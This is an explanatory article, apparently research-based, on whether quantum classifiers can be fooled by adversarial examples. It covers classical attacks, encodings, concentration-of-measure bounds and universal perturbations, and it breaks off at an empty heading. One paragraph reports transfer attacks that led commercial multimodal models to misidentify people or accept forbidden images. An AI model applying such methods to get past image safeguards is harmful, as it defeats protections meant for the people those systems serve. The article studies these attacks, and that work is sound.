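# Quantum Adversarial Learning: Can Quantum Classifiers Be Fooled Like Classical Ones?

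## Quantum classifiers and adversarial examples

Quantum adversarial learning is the study of how machine-learning models that run on quantum computers behave under deliberate manipulation, and how to protect them. Most of the work concerns classifiers, models that take an input such as a photograph and return a label such as "cat". Classical neural networks do this well, but an attacker can make them return the wrong label by altering a photograph in a computed pattern too slight for a person to notice. The altered photograph is called an adversarial example. Researchers want to know whether quantum classifiers share this weakness, and whether quantum mechanics makes it worse or provides a remedy.

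*Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning* (Razavi-Far, Meymani and colleagues, 2026) dates the start of the field to 2019 and that of its classical counterpart to fifteen years earlier. From early on, theory has given reasons to expect both vulnerability and robustness, as *Towards quantum enhanced adversarial robustness in machine learning* (West, Tsang and colleagues, 2023) explains. The geometry of the spaces that quantum states occupy suggests that quantum classifiers could be extremely easy to attack. But physics limits how well any device can tell two similar quantum states apart, and that limit might serve as a defence that classical networks lack. Quantum generative adversarial networks, in which two models train in competition so that one learns to produce realistic data, are a different subject despite the shared word "adversarial".

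### Adversarial examples in classical networks

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give the standard definition. A classifier assigns to an input x a probability p(c | x) for every class c, and returns the class with the highest probability. If c* is the correct class, an attacker looks for a perturbation δ such that

argmax p(c | x + δ) ≠ c*  and  ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

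The first condition requires the label to be wrong. The second keeps the change small by limiting its size to ε, the perturbation budget. The double bars denote the chosen measure of size, which for images is usually the largest change to any single colour value. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255, which lets the attacker shift each colour value by up to about 3% of its full range.

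Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly and that no permitted perturbation can push to a wrong label. Nobody can search every permitted perturbation, so researchers run a set of strong attacks and count the inputs the model still labels correctly. The result is an upper bound, since a better attack might succeed where these failed. Salvatore and colleagues report 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0% robust accuracy for an ordinary, undefended network on CIFAR-10.

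West and colleagues attacked a network that reads handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection, and found that it kept its accuracy when the pixels changed at random but lost it when the changes were the same size and computed to mislead it. Part of the reason can be seen in a simple model that adds up 784 pixel values, each multiplied by +w or −w, and compares the total with a threshold. If every pixel moves by ε in a random direction, most of the changes cancel, and the total typically moves by about 28εw (28 is the square root of 784). If the attacker picks each direction to match the sign of the weight, all the changes add up and the total moves by 784εw. Deep networks are not simple sums, but for small changes to the input they behave enough like them for the same effect to appear.

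Salvatore and colleagues propose a geometric explanation that bears more directly on the quantum case. They took all the images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence and estimated how many dimensions this set spans. For CIFAR-10, where each image consists of 3,072 numbers, the network's "cat" set spanned about 3,060 dimensions, while real photographs of a single class span about 10 by the same measure. A set that extends in almost every direction passes close to almost every point, so any photograph of a dog has an image nearby that the network labels "cat". Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets had higher robust accuracy, as the hypothesis predicts. The evidence is a correlation, supported by a calculation on an idealised shape, and other explanations are still possible.

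### Kinds of attack

Most of the field uses terms from a taxonomy published by the US standards agency, NIST (2025). Adversarial examples are a form of evasion attack, in which the attacker alters the inputs to a trained model. In a poisoning attack, the attacker inserts or modifies training samples so that the model learns the wrong thing.

Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, they know everything about the model, including its architecture and weights, and can calculate exactly how each change to the input affects the output. Few real attackers have that knowledge, but NIST studies the case because it tests a system against the worst adversary. In a black-box attack, they know little or nothing about the model and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. In a grey-box attack, they have partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights. A transfer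 attack is a black-box method in which the attacker trains or downloads a substitute model, computes adversarial examples against it, and uses them on the target. It requires no contact with the target during preparation and works surprisingly often.

A targeted attack is meant to cause one particular wrong label, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. With only two classes, as in a large share of experiments with quantum classifiers, the two are equivalent because there is only one wrong label.

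### How exposed classical models remain

The idea of tricking a classifier is older than deep learning. NIST traces it to theoretical work in 1988 and attacks on spam filters in 2004; attacks that fool neural networks with nearly invisible changes date from 2013. Many defences have been proposed since then, and NIST describes a history in which researchers tested their defences against weak attacks and others broke them with stronger ones. Adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model their correct labels, has held up best.

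Defending a classifier helps a good deal, but it lowers accuracy on clean images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 defended models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with undefended ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model labels 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% under attack at the usual budget. An attacker can still make it mislabel about one in five of the images it would otherwise get right, and its clean accuracy is 5.9 percentage points below that of the best undefended network. Defended models do worse on harder tasks. The 38 tested on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, average 32% under attack. Bunzel's entries stop in 2024. For ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used four strong defended models. The best scored 79.7% on a sample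 of 1,000 clean images and 62.3% under attack at half the CIFAR-10 budget.

Reznik and colleagues also looked beyond the budget, using an image generator to search for pictures on which two defended models confidently disagreed. They asked 60 people which of the two labels was right, and each model matched the human answers about half the time. The average had to be 50%, because the models gave opposite answers to a two-way question and exactly one of them had to agree with any given person. A better guide is how 17 other defended models, which had no part in making the pictures, labeled them. These models agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time, so stability inside a small budget evidently does not give a network the same category boundaries as a person.

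Large commercial models are also vulnerable to adversarial examples. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used methods about a decade old to compute perturbations, with freely available image models as substitutes for the targets. They then submitted the perturbed images to systems including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, without any knowledge of the systems' internals. Attacks meant to make the systems misidentify people or accept forbidden images had success rates of 22% to 100% across six models. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a newer method and achieved an average success rate of 77.1% over ten frontier models, compared with 36.2% and 44.0% for two earlier methods using the same substitute models. Having a model reason more before answering did not reliably protect it.

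To improve on the classical state of the art, a quantum classifier would need to beat a defended classical network on the same data and at the same budget, though it would not need to be invulnerable. Beating an undefended network provides little evidence of an improvement.

### From an input to a label on a quantum computer

A qubit is the basic unit of a quantum computer. Its state has the form α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where |0⟩ and |1⟩ correspond to the two values of an ordinary bit and the amplitudes α and β are complex numbers with |α|² + |β|² = 1. When both amplitudes are nonzero, the qubit is in a superposition. A register of n qubits has 2ⁿ amplitudes, one for each string of n zeros and ones. Ten qubits therefore have 1,024 amplitudes, and twenty have about a million. Qubits are entangled when their joint state cannot be reproduced by describing each qubit separately.

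No one can read the amplitudes directly. A measurement returns one random string of zeros and ones, whose probability is the squared magnitude of its amplitude, and destroys the superposition. To learn anything more precise, the operator has to prepare the same state and run the circuit many times, and each run is called a shot.

A quantum classifier in its most common form has three parts, which West and colleagues describe in order. Encoding gates first load the input into a quantum state. Then comes the variational circuit, several layers of gates that rotate single qubits and entangle pairs of them. The rotation angles are adjustable and play the role that weights play in a neural network. Finally the operator measures one of the qubits, scores +1 for each 0 and −1 for each 1, and averages over many shots. The average estimates an expectation value,

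y = P(0) − P(1),

which lies between −1 and 1. If y is positive the classifier assigns one label, and if y is negative it assigns the other. With more than two classes, designers measure several quantities and take the largest.

During training, the quantum processor repeatedly runs the circuit, and a classical computer compares the outputs with the correct labels and adjusts the circuit's angles. To decide which way to adjust an angle, the computer can use the parameter-shift rule, which calculates the slope of the output from runs at two shifted values of that angle. The slope is exact apart from the randomness of the shots. An attacker can use the same rule to calculate how the output responds to an input that enters the circuit as an angle.

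The choice of encoding affects which changes to an input can reach a quantum classifier. Pira and Rebentrost (2026) describe the main options in *Fundamentals of Quantum Machine Learning and Robustness*. The simplest is basis encoding, which turns a string of bits into the quantum state labeled by the same string. Amplitude encoding writes a vector of numbers into the amplitudes of a state. A vector of length N needs only about log₂ N qubits, so the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit fit into ten, with the unused amplitudes set to zero. Because the squared amplitudes must add up to 1, the vector is scaled to length 1, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become 0.6|0⟩ + 0.8|1⟩. For the same reason, an attacker who brightens a picture by multiplying every pixel by the same factor doesn't change the encoded state.

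Angle encoding uses each number as the rotation angle of a qubit. It is easy to implement on hardware but needs many qubits. At one pixel per qubit, the same digit would take 784. Designers reduce this number by shrinking the image or by feeding numbers in at several points in the circuit, a technique called data re-uploading.

### How far apart two quantum states are

A small change to an image means a small change in its pixel values. Researchers need other measures for quantum states, and two are common in the field.

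Fidelity measures how much two states overlap. For states |ψ⟩ and |φ⟩ that are known exactly (pure states), it is F = |⟨ψ|φ⟩|², where ⟨ψ|φ⟩ is the inner product of the two lists of amplitudes. It equals 1 for identical states and 0 for states that a suitable measurement can tell apart with certainty. Some papers leave out the square, so a fidelity of 0.95 in one paper may correspond to 0.90 in another.

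The other measure also covers noisy states. Noise, or uncertainty about which state a device has prepared, leads to a mixture, and physicists represent mixtures by a density matrix, ρ. For a pure state it is |ψ⟩⟨ψ|, and for a mixture it is the average of such matrices, weighted by their probabilities. The trace distance between two states ρ and σ is

T = ½ ‖ρ − σ‖₁,

where the 1-norm, ‖·‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values of the eigenvalues of the difference. It runs from 0 to 1 and has a direct physical meaning: no measurement of any kind can give an outcome whose probability differs by more than T between the two states. For pure states T = √(1 − F), which makes fidelity a slightly treacherous guide. A fidelity of 0.99 sounds like near identity, yet it corresponds to a trace distance of 0.1, enough to shift the probability of some outcome by ten percentage points.

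The margin of an input is |y|, the distance between the classifier's output y and 0, where the label changes. Since y is the difference between two probabilities that add up to 1, moving the state by a trace distance T changes y by at most 2T. An attacker therefore has to move the state by a trace distance of at least |y|/2 to flip the label.

Training cannot remove this limit. Noiseless quantum gates are reversible and preserve the fidelity and trace distance between any two states. If the data enter only at the start of the circuit, two encoded inputs are therefore as close at the measurement as they were after encoding, whatever angles training has chosen. The layers of a classical network, by contrast, can amplify a tiny difference into a large one. Quantum classifiers can still be fooled, because a small change is enough to alter the predicted class wherever the margin is small, and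 margins can shrink as the number of qubits grows.

### A classifier with one qubit

All of this fits into a single qubit. Take an input x between 0 and π/2 and encode it as

cos x |0⟩ + sin x |1⟩,

the one-qubit case of an encoding that West and colleagues discuss. The trained circuit can be a single rotation that adds an angle θ to x. Measurement then gives 0 with probability cos²(x + θ) and 1 with probability sin²(x + θ), so that y = cos 2(x + θ). Suppose training has settled on θ = 0. The output is y = cos 2x, and the label changes where y crosses zero, at x = π/4, or about 0.785.

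| Input x | Output y | Probability of measuring 0 | Label | Change in x needed to reach the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.96 | + | 0.59 |
| 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.54 | + | 0.035 |
| 0.80 | −0.03 | 0.49 | − | 0.015 |

An attacker can flip the label of an input at 0.75 by moving it to 0.80. The fidelity of the two states is cos²(0.05), or 0.9975, and their trace distance T is 0.05. The output changes by 0.10, almost exactly the maximum of 2T. Flipping the label of an input at 0.20 takes a much larger change. The attacker would have to move it by about 0.59, which lowers the fidelity with the original state to 0.69.

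With a budget of ε = 0.05, the attacker can flip the classification of every input within 0.05 of the boundary and no others. If inputs are spread evenly over the range, about 6% of them are that close, so a classifier with perfect clean accuracy would have a robust accuracy of about 94%. Changing θ would move the boundary, but the vulnerable region around it would stay the same width.

Unlike a classical network, a quantum classifier can give different labels to the same input near the boundary, because the operator estimates y from a finite number of shots. In the example, the two outcomes are nearly equally likely at x = 0.80. With 1,000 shots, the estimate of y has a standard error of about 0.03, as large as y itself. In roughly one attempt out of six, the estimate comes out positive and the attack appears to fail.

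### Two kinds of attacker

In the one-qubit example, the attacker changed the number x and let the quantum computer encode it. An attacker with access to the qubit could have changed its state directly. Razavi-Far and colleagues classify both as attacks on the input, but the two attackers have different access, and many disagreements in the literature arise because authors assume different attackers.

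An attacker can change the classical data before encoding, altering pixels or sensor readings as in attacks on classical networks. The attack budget limits how much those values can change, and the attacker can produce only states that the encoding can produce. An attacker can also change the quantum state itself, either after encoding or when the data were quantum from the start, such as the state of a material in a physics experiment. The budget then limits the change in the state, measured by fidelity or trace distance, and the attacker can produce any state within that limit.

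With a single qubit, an attacker who can alter the quantum state has no advantage over one who can alter only the input data, because the shortest path from cos x |0⟩ + sin x |1⟩ to the decision boundary passes through states of the same form. The difference between the two attackers grows quickly with more qubits. If a ten-qubit classifier uses angle encoding with one number per qubit, an attacker on the data controls 10 numbers, while an attacker on the state can alter all 2,046 real numbers needed to describe a pure state of ten qubits. Almost none of the states that the second attacker can reach correspond to any input.

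A proof that no state within trace distance T changes the label therefore also rules out successful attacks on the data that move the encoded state by no more than T. However, proving that a harmful state exists nearby does not show that altering a photograph can produce it. Pira and Rebentrost suggest also distinguishing attackers by whether they have a quantum computer. An attacker with only classical machines may be unable to work out which change to a large quantum state would do damage.

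### Today's quantum classifiers

Quantum classifiers are still small. In *Image Classification on IBM Quantum Computers*, Park, Cha and colleagues (2026) say that experiments on hardware have mostly handled two or a few classes. They classified all ten MNIST digits on a 127-qubit processor, using a circuit small enough to run several copies side by side. The quantum part showed no advantage in accuracy per parameter over a classical network of matched capacity. In *Quantum neural network equipped with backpropagation on a qudit processor*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a single trapped calcium ion with more than two levels instead of a set of qubits, and reached 95.7% accuracy on a test set of images. For quantum data, *Hybrid Quantum-Classical Neural Networks for Recognizing Quantum Phases* (2026) describes a classifier on a 17-qubit processor that recognised a topological phase, a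 kind of order in a quantum material, with over 99% accuracy from ten shots per state.

No one has yet shown that quantum classifiers have a practical advantage on ordinary data. *Matched but Not Better* (2026) compared quantum and classical models on six clinical datasets, using identical inputs, data splits and tuning budgets. The quantum models approached the performance of the classical ones but never exceeded it. *Quantum vs. Classical Machine Learning* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven pairs of models and found no overall gain in prediction or training time, and *Benchmarking Quantum and Classical Machine Learning Models on Oncological Data* (2026) reached the same conclusion for cancer data. The consultancy KPMG advertises a gain of 2–3 percentage points on satellite images with IBM hardware, but this promotional claim does not outweigh three controlled comparisons, particularly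 since tuning alone can shift accuracy by that much.

Theory is more encouraging. *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (2026) proves that a small quantum computer can classify very large classical datasets for which any classical machine with equal performance would have to be exponentially larger. The advantage is in machine size, and the proof concerns a specially designed algorithm, whereas the benchmarks tested the small circuits that exist now. One of its authors concedes in *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI* (Quantum Frontiers) that conclusive evidence of large advantages in real applications is still limited to a few niches, such as simulating quantum materials and breaking codes. West and colleagues have raised the possibility that a quantum classifier no faster than a classical one, and no more accurate on clean data, would still be worth having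 if it were harder to attack.

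## Why more qubits can bring inputs closer to the decision boundary

To flip a label, an attacker has to move the input's state by a trace distance of at least half the input's margin. How vulnerable quantum classifiers become as they grow therefore depends on how their margins change. In the field's first year, theorists argued that almost all margins shrink exponentially with the number of qubits, for any classifier and training method. The argument relies on a property of high-dimensional spaces that also applies to classical data.

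### Concentration of measure

A random point on a sphere with many dimensions almost always lies close to the equator, whereas on a globe it may well lie far away. The squares of the point's N coordinates add up to 1, so each coordinate is typically about 1/√N, and one of those coordinates is the height above the equator. The typical height is 0.58 in three dimensions, 0.32 in ten and 0.03 in 1,024. West and colleagues plotted 100 random points for each of these cases, and in 1,024 dimensions the points form a thin band. A sphere looks the same from every direction, so nearly all points lie close to whichever equator is chosen.

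Of all the sets that fill half a sphere, a hemisphere leaves the most points far away from it, so any other boundary that splits the sphere in half has at least as many points near it as an equator does. Concentration of measure is the general form of this fact: in many high-dimensional spaces, nearly all points lie close to the boundary of any set that fills half the space. The concentration function α(b) is the largest share of a space that can lie farther than b from a set filling at least half of it. A series of spaces is a normal Lévy family if α(b) is at most k₁ exp(−k₂b²N), where N is the dimension and the constants k₁ and k₂ stay the same as N grows. In such a family, the distance from a half-filling set within which nearly all points lie shrinks as 1/√N.

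### The argument for classical classifiers

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, used this geometry to prove a theorem about classifiers. The inputs that a classifier mislabels form its error region. If that region contains 1% of inputs, the definition of α does not apply to it directly, because 1% is less than half, so the proof takes two steps.

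If the error region covers 1% of the space and b is large enough that α(b) is below 1%, then the points within b of the error region fill at least half the space. If they filled less than half, the remaining points would fill more than half, and over 99% of the space would lie within b of them. That 99% would have to include part of the error region, which is impossible because the remaining points are by definition farther than b from it. Since the points within b of the error region fill at least half the space, all but a share α(b₂) of the space lies within b₂ of them, and so within b + b₂ of the error region. An attacker who can move an input by b + b₂ can therefore push almost any input into the error region, even though it covers only 1% of the space.

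The proof doesn't depend on quantum mechanics or on the classifier's design. For example, if each input consists of many numbers that vary independently, we can measure an attack by how many of them it changes. With 10,000 numbers and a 1% error rate, an attack that changes about 300 of them (3%) can make the classifier mislabel 99% of inputs. With a million numbers and the same error rate, it needs to change about 3,000 (0.3%).

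The pixels of a photograph do not vary independently, and Mahloujifar and colleagues leave open whether natural images form a concentrated space. Their proof also does not show how to find the mislabelled input. When the input consists of independent numbers, *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) describes attacks that can find it in time that grows only as a power of the input size, provided the error rate is not negligible.

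### Liu and Wittek's bound

Liu and Wittek (2019) applied the theorem to quantum states in *Vulnerability of quantum classification to adversarial perturbations*. In their set-up, Alice wants to classify a pure state of n qubits, whose state space has dimension d = 2ⁿ. She knows which state she wants but cannot prepare it, so she orders copies from Bob, who may deliver something slightly different. The state is Haar-random, meaning every pure state is equally likely.

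Liu and Wittek describe each state by the unitary that produces it from a fixed starting state. A unitary is the matrix of a noiseless circuit. The unitaries of dimension d form a normal Lévy family with k₁ = √2 and k₂ = 1/4, and from this they derive

ε² < (4/d) ln( 2 / (μ(M)(1 − R)) ).

M is the set of states that the classifier mislabels, and μ(M) is the probability of drawing one, which is the ordinary error rate. Adversarial risk is the probability that a random input has a mislabelled state within distance ε, and R is the adversarial risk Alice is willing to accept. ε is the Hilbert–Schmidt distance between the unitary Alice wants and the one Bob applies, calculated by subtracting one matrix from the other, squaring the magnitudes of all the entries, adding them up and taking the square root. If Bob can deviate by more than this ε without Alice noticing, her risk exceeds R.

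With an error rate of 5% and an accepted risk of 50%, the limit on ε is 0.13 for ten qubits and 0.004 for twenty. For comparison, two random unitaries on ten qubits are about 45 apart. Better training hardly helps, because the error rate enters the formula only through a logarithm. Cutting it from 5% to one in a million raises the ten-qubit limit from 0.13 to 0.24. (The formula is a little too strict because Liu and Wittek add the squares of the lengths of two steps in the proof, when they should add the lengths themselves. The correct ten-qubit limit at a 5% error rate is 0.18, and the dependence on d is the same.) The bound gives no limit if the error rate is exactly zero, but a classifier that learned from examples almost always makes some errors.

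Alice could protect herself by testing some of Bob's copies. Liu and Wittek calculate that she would have to verify the fidelity to a precision η of order 1/d². Estimating a fidelity takes at least 1/(Δη²) copies, where Δ is the probability that the estimate fails, so she would need at least order d⁴ copies, or about 10¹² for ten qubits. Testing that many copies would cancel any exponential speed-up the quantum classifier offered. They get the same figure for a second arrangement, in which Alice trusts her states but Bob builds the circuit.

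### An elementary derivation

The size of the effect follows from a short calculation that needs none of this machinery. Take a Haar-random state and a classifier that measures one qubit after its circuit, with output y = P(0) − P(1). The circuit turns a Haar-random state into another Haar-random state, so its trained angles make no difference. Half of the d squared amplitudes contribute to P(0) and the other half to P(1). Each is 1/d on average and fluctuates by about the same amount. In y the averages cancel, and the d fluctuations add up like the steps of a random walk, to about √d × 1/d. The typical size of y is therefore

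|y| ≈ 1/√d = 2^(−n/2),

which is 0.03 for ten qubits, 0.001 for twenty and 0.00003 for thirty.

To find the nearest state with a different label, we can write the state as cos x |A⟩ + sin x |B⟩, where |A⟩ and |B⟩ have length 1 and the measurement gives 0 for |A⟩ and 1 for |B⟩. Then y = cos 2x, as in the one-qubit classifier of the previous section, where a small step across the boundary shifted y by almost exactly twice the step's trace distance. The same step works here, so the attacker needs a trace distance of only about |y|/2, or 0.016 for ten qubits.

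How much a change to the input shifts y depends heavily on the direction of the change. With ten qubits, there are over two thousand independent directions, and a random change typically shifts y by only about a forty-fifth as much as a change of the same size in the most effective direction. Liu and Wittek similarly note that random disturbances may never reach a mislabelled state that a deliberate attacker can reach.

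### Why papers quote different exponents

The same change of state looks larger or smaller depending on how one measures it. For a typical Haar-random state, the derivation gives these distances to the boundary:

| Measure of the change | Size for n qubits | 10 qubits | 20 qubits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace distance | ½ · 2^(−n/2) | 0.016 | 0.0005 |
| Trace norm (twice the trace distance) | 2^(−n/2) | 0.03 | 0.001 |
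| 1 − fidelity | ¼ · 2^(−n) | 0.0002 | 0.0000002 |
| Distance between unitaries, ε | 0.7 · 2^(−n/2) | 0.02 | 0.0007 |
| Squared distance between unitaries, ε² | ½ · 2^(−n) | 0.0005 | 0.0000005 |

Liu and Wittek's bound on ε agrees with the table, but their figure for the fidelity does not. They have 1 − F falling as 1/d², or 2^(−2n), where the derivation gives 2^(−n). The discrepancy comes from an inequality in their appendix,

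ε² ≥ 2d(1 − |⟨ψ₁|ψ₂⟩|),

which is meant to relate the distance between two unitaries to the overlap of the states they produce. A simple case contradicts it. Take a unitary that rotates one basis state into another, and the second back into the first with a minus sign, while leaving all the others alone. It differs from doing nothing by ε² = 4 in any dimension. Yet it turns the first basis state into a perfectly distinguishable one, for which the right-hand side is 2d. The valid inequality has 2 in place of 2d. With that correction, 1 − F is of order 1/d, and Liu and Wittek's own method of counting gives order d² copies instead of d⁴.

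Liao, Convy and colleagues (2021), in *Robust in Practice*, reuse the faulty inequality and report that the trace norm falls as 2^(−n), when it should fall as 2^(−n/2). West and colleagues also quote 2^(−n) but don't name a distance; this scaling is correct only for 1 − F and squared distances. Gong and Deng (2021), in *Universal adversarial examples and perturbations for quantum classifiers*, give a term of order 2^(−n) for the "perturbation strength", but in their theorem this is ε², so ε falls as 2^(−n/2).

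None of these corrections solves Alice's problem, because d² copies is still exponential in the number of qubits. In the best case, she could use a measurement that the correct state always passes and a tampered one fails with probability 1 − F. She would then expect to catch Bob after about 1/(1 − F) copies, or around 4d. But even when nobody is attacking, she needs at least 1/y² shots, or about d, to read the sign of y. With twenty qubits, that is about a million shots per input. A classifier of Haar-random states therefore loses any exponential speed-up.

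### What counts as a successful attack

Mahloujifar and colleagues use error-region risk, as do Liu and Wittek. Under this definition, an attack succeeds if the classifier's label for the altered input differs from that input's true label. Liao and colleagues prefer prediction-change risk, where an attack succeeds if the alteration changes the classifier's label.

The two risks can differ considerably even for the one-qubit classifier. Suppose the true boundary is at π/4 (about 0.785) and the classifier has learned it exactly. It never mislabels an input, so its error-region risk is zero at every budget, but its prediction-change risk at a budget of 0.05 is the 6% calculated earlier. If training had put the boundary at 0.80 instead, the classifier would mislabel just under 1% of inputs, and its error-region risk at the same budget would be about 7%.

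Error-region risk requires a true label for every possible state, but nobody can say what the true label is for pure noise or a picture halfway between a 3 and an 8. Prediction-change risk doesn't need true labels, but it also counts cases in which the input really has changed class. The two measures usually agree for small perturbations of photographs. Liao and colleagues prove that Haar-random states are about equally vulnerable under either measure, as long as no single class fills almost the whole space. Their disagreement with Liu and Wittek is about which states a classifier will receive as input.

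### States that encode real data

Practical tasks do not require classifying Haar-random states. Liao and colleagues consider images under angle encoding, which assigns each pixel to one qubit and maps its brightness, from 0 to 1, to an angle from 0 to π/2. The resulting states occupy so little of the full space that a random unitary has zero probability of producing one.

They try to apply the theorem to a classifier that separates handwritten zeros from ones. The designer could put every state that shows neither digit into a third class, but that class would have probability 1 and the theorem would give no limit. Or the designer could divide the whole space between the two digits. The theorem would then apply, but it would describe the risk for a random state, which almost certainly looks like neither digit, and would give no information about the risk for a picture of a zero.

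For a more realistic model, Liao and colleagues use a generator, a trained model that turns a list of normally distributed random numbers into an image. The space of these lists is the Gaussian latent space. They assume that the generator is smooth, meaning that if two lists are a distance t apart, the encoded states differ by at most ω(t) in trace norm, where the function ω depends on the generator and the encoding. Gaussian spaces are also concentrated, but the distances, measured in standard deviations, do not shrink as the number of dimensions grows. If neither class takes up more than half the latent space, at least half of all points lie within 1.4 standard deviations of the other class, and at least 95% lie within 2.5. So for at least 95% of generated images, the encoded state is within ω(2.5) in trace norm of one with a different label.

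The dependence on the number of qubits comes from the encoding. Liao and colleagues assume that the total change in brightness across all pixels stays fixed as the number of pixels n grows. Each pixel then changes by order 1/n, which lowers its qubit's fidelity by about 1/n². Over n qubits the loss adds up to order 1/n, and the trace-norm distance scales as its square root, 1/√n. Going from 10 to 1,000 qubits therefore shrinks the distance by a factor of 10, compared with about 10¹⁴⁹ for Haar-random states.

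This scaling depends heavily on how the attacker's changes are limited. If the attacker can change every pixel by the same amount regardless of image size, the encoded states of the original and altered images move farther apart as pixels are added. For example, changing each of 100 pixels by 0.1 lowers the fidelity between the two states to 0.08.

The more serious limitation is that the result is an upper bound on robustness. Liao and colleagues prove that this bound falls no faster than 1/√n, but not that any classifier comes near it. West and colleagues treat the bound as a guarantee when they describe 1/√n as the perturbation strength that an attack needs. Liao and colleagues expect real classifiers to fall short of the bound, and mention that on some datasets good classical networks are one or two orders of magnitude less robust than the corresponding bound allows. Their argument removes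 one reason to expect exponential vulnerability on realistic data, but it does not rule out others.

They do guarantee some protection if the operator measures each qubit of an incoming state separately, finds the pixel values that fit best, encodes those values again and classifies the result. An attacker who can prepare any state then gains only a limited advantage over one who must submit a valid image. But the guarantee is weak. With ten qubits, if the nearest valid image with another label is 0.5 away in trace norm, the attacker who can prepare any state may still succeed at a distance of about 0.003.

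### One attack on many classifiers

Gong and Deng asked whether an attacker can fool several quantum classifiers at once. They keep Liu and Wittek's assumptions (Haar-random inputs, error-region risk and distances between unitaries) and consider k classifiers, of which the most accurate has an error rate of μ_min. If

ε² ≥ (4/d) ln( 2k / (μ_min(1 − R₀)) ),

then the "universal adversarial risk" is at least R₀. The proof raises the budget slightly, until each classifier leaves at most a share (1 − R₀)/k of inputs out of the attacker's reach. Together the k classifiers then leave at most 1 − R₀. With the figures used earlier, going from one classifier to eight raises ε from 0.13 to 0.16 on ten qubits.

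This result is weaker than its name suggests. Under Gong and Deng's definition, an input counts towards the universal risk if each classifier has some mislabelled state nearby, but that state can differ between classifiers. The theorem does not guarantee that any single state fools them all. If such states do exist, the single-classifier bound applies to them, with μ(M) now measuring how common they are. Suppose eight classifiers each err on 5% of inputs, independently. All eight then err together on about 4 inputs in 100 billion, and ε rises to 0.31. That is still small, but ε² now grows in proportion to k rather than log k.

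Real classifiers do not err independently. According to the supplement to Gong and Deng's paper, all eight classifiers in their simulations mislabelled the same five of 100 test states before any attack. Two were quantum convolutional networks, which repeat a small pattern of gates across the qubits, and the other six were variational circuits of five to ten layers. They had 44 to 279 adjustable angles. The test states were ground states, or lowest-energy states, of a chain of quantum magnets, and the classifiers told its two phases apart with 92% to 96% accuracy.

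With a perturbation strength of 0.18, an attacker with full knowledge of three classifiers could turn 37% of the test states into adversarial examples for all three. Gong and Deng also attacked images of the digits 1 and 9, which they shrank to 16 × 16 pixels and loaded into eight qubits by amplitude encoding. They found altered digits that fooled all eight classifiers, stayed easy for a person to read and had a fidelity of about 96% with the originals. These simulations are better evidence for universal adversarial examples than the theorem, although they cover only small circuits trained on the same data.

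### One perturbation for many inputs

An attacker might also look for a universal perturbation, a single change that works on every input. Gong and Deng model it as one fixed unitary applied to all states. They prove that for Haar-random inputs, this doesn't change the error rate on average, because the states remain Haar-random after the unitary is applied. On 1,000 random inputs, the measured error rate will be within 4.3 percentage points of the original rate with 95% probability.

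The result relies on the error-region standard and requires the attacker to fix the unitary without looking at the inputs. A unitary that swapped the classifier's two outcomes would reverse every predicted label, but error-region risk would not count these reversals as errors, because it compares the prediction for each altered state with that state's own true label.

In simulation, Gong and Deng put an extra layer of gates in front of a trained classifier and adjusted the layer to make the classifier perform as badly as possible on a given set of inputs. Accuracy on the magnet states fell quickly and levelled off at about 50%. For digits, the attack needed a much larger change than before. The altered images had a fidelity of about 78% with the originals, and the change was plainly visible.

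Gong and Deng also derive a lower bound on a classifier's error, averaged over all possible true labellings, and conclude that this error approaches 100% as the number of qubits grows. This cannot be right with two labels, because random guessing is right half the time, yet the formula gives an error of at least 99.8% for ten qubits and no training data. The derivation starts from a theorem about predicting the entire output state of an unknown circuit, which does become nearly impossible in high dimensions, but a classifier only has to predict one of two labels.

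### From random states to trained classifiers

The word "exponential" in these results refers to the number of qubits, which can make comparisons with classical classifiers misleading. With amplitude encoding, a quantum classifier of handwritten digits works in 1,024 dimensions, while a classical network that reads the same pixels works in 784. If inputs were spread evenly over each space, their typical distance from the boundary would be of the same order in both. Each added qubit doubles both the dimension and the number of pixels that can be encoded.

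Training counteracts concentration by placing the boundary away from the training examples. But as Liao and colleagues point out, a boundary that separates two sizeable classes has to pass through the distribution of realistic inputs, and new inputs that fall near it will be easy to attack.

The number of shots gives a firmer limit. With 10,000 shots, the standard error of y is at most about 0.01, so the operator can rely on a label only where the margin is at least about 0.02. Flipping the expected label of such an input takes a trace distance of at least 0.01, regardless of the number of qubits. For a typical Haar-random state of twenty qubits, a trace distance of 0.0005 is enough to flip the label. The operator therefore could not have reliably read the label of an input that an exponentially small change can flip. A usable classifier may still be vulnerable, because 0.01 is a small distance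 and the pixel change needed to produce it depends on the encoding.

Gong and Deng's digits allow a rough comparison of trained classifiers with the random case. A typical Haar-random state of eight qubits is a trace distance of about 0.03 from the boundary. The altered digits that fooled all eight classifiers had moved by 0.2 or 0.28, depending on whether the reported fidelity is defined with the square. Part of that gap may come from the attack, which had to fool all eight classifiers at once and did not search for the smallest change that would work.

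## How attacks on quantum classifiers are computed

Concentration of measure implies that a mislabelled state may lie close to a correctly labelled one, but it gives no method for finding the mislabelled state. An attacker who knows the trained classifier can search for one with the tools used to train it. In training, these tools adjust the circuit's angles to reduce the classifier's mistakes on fixed data. The attacker instead uses them to adjust the input, with the angles fixed, until the classifier mislabels it.

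### The gradient of the loss

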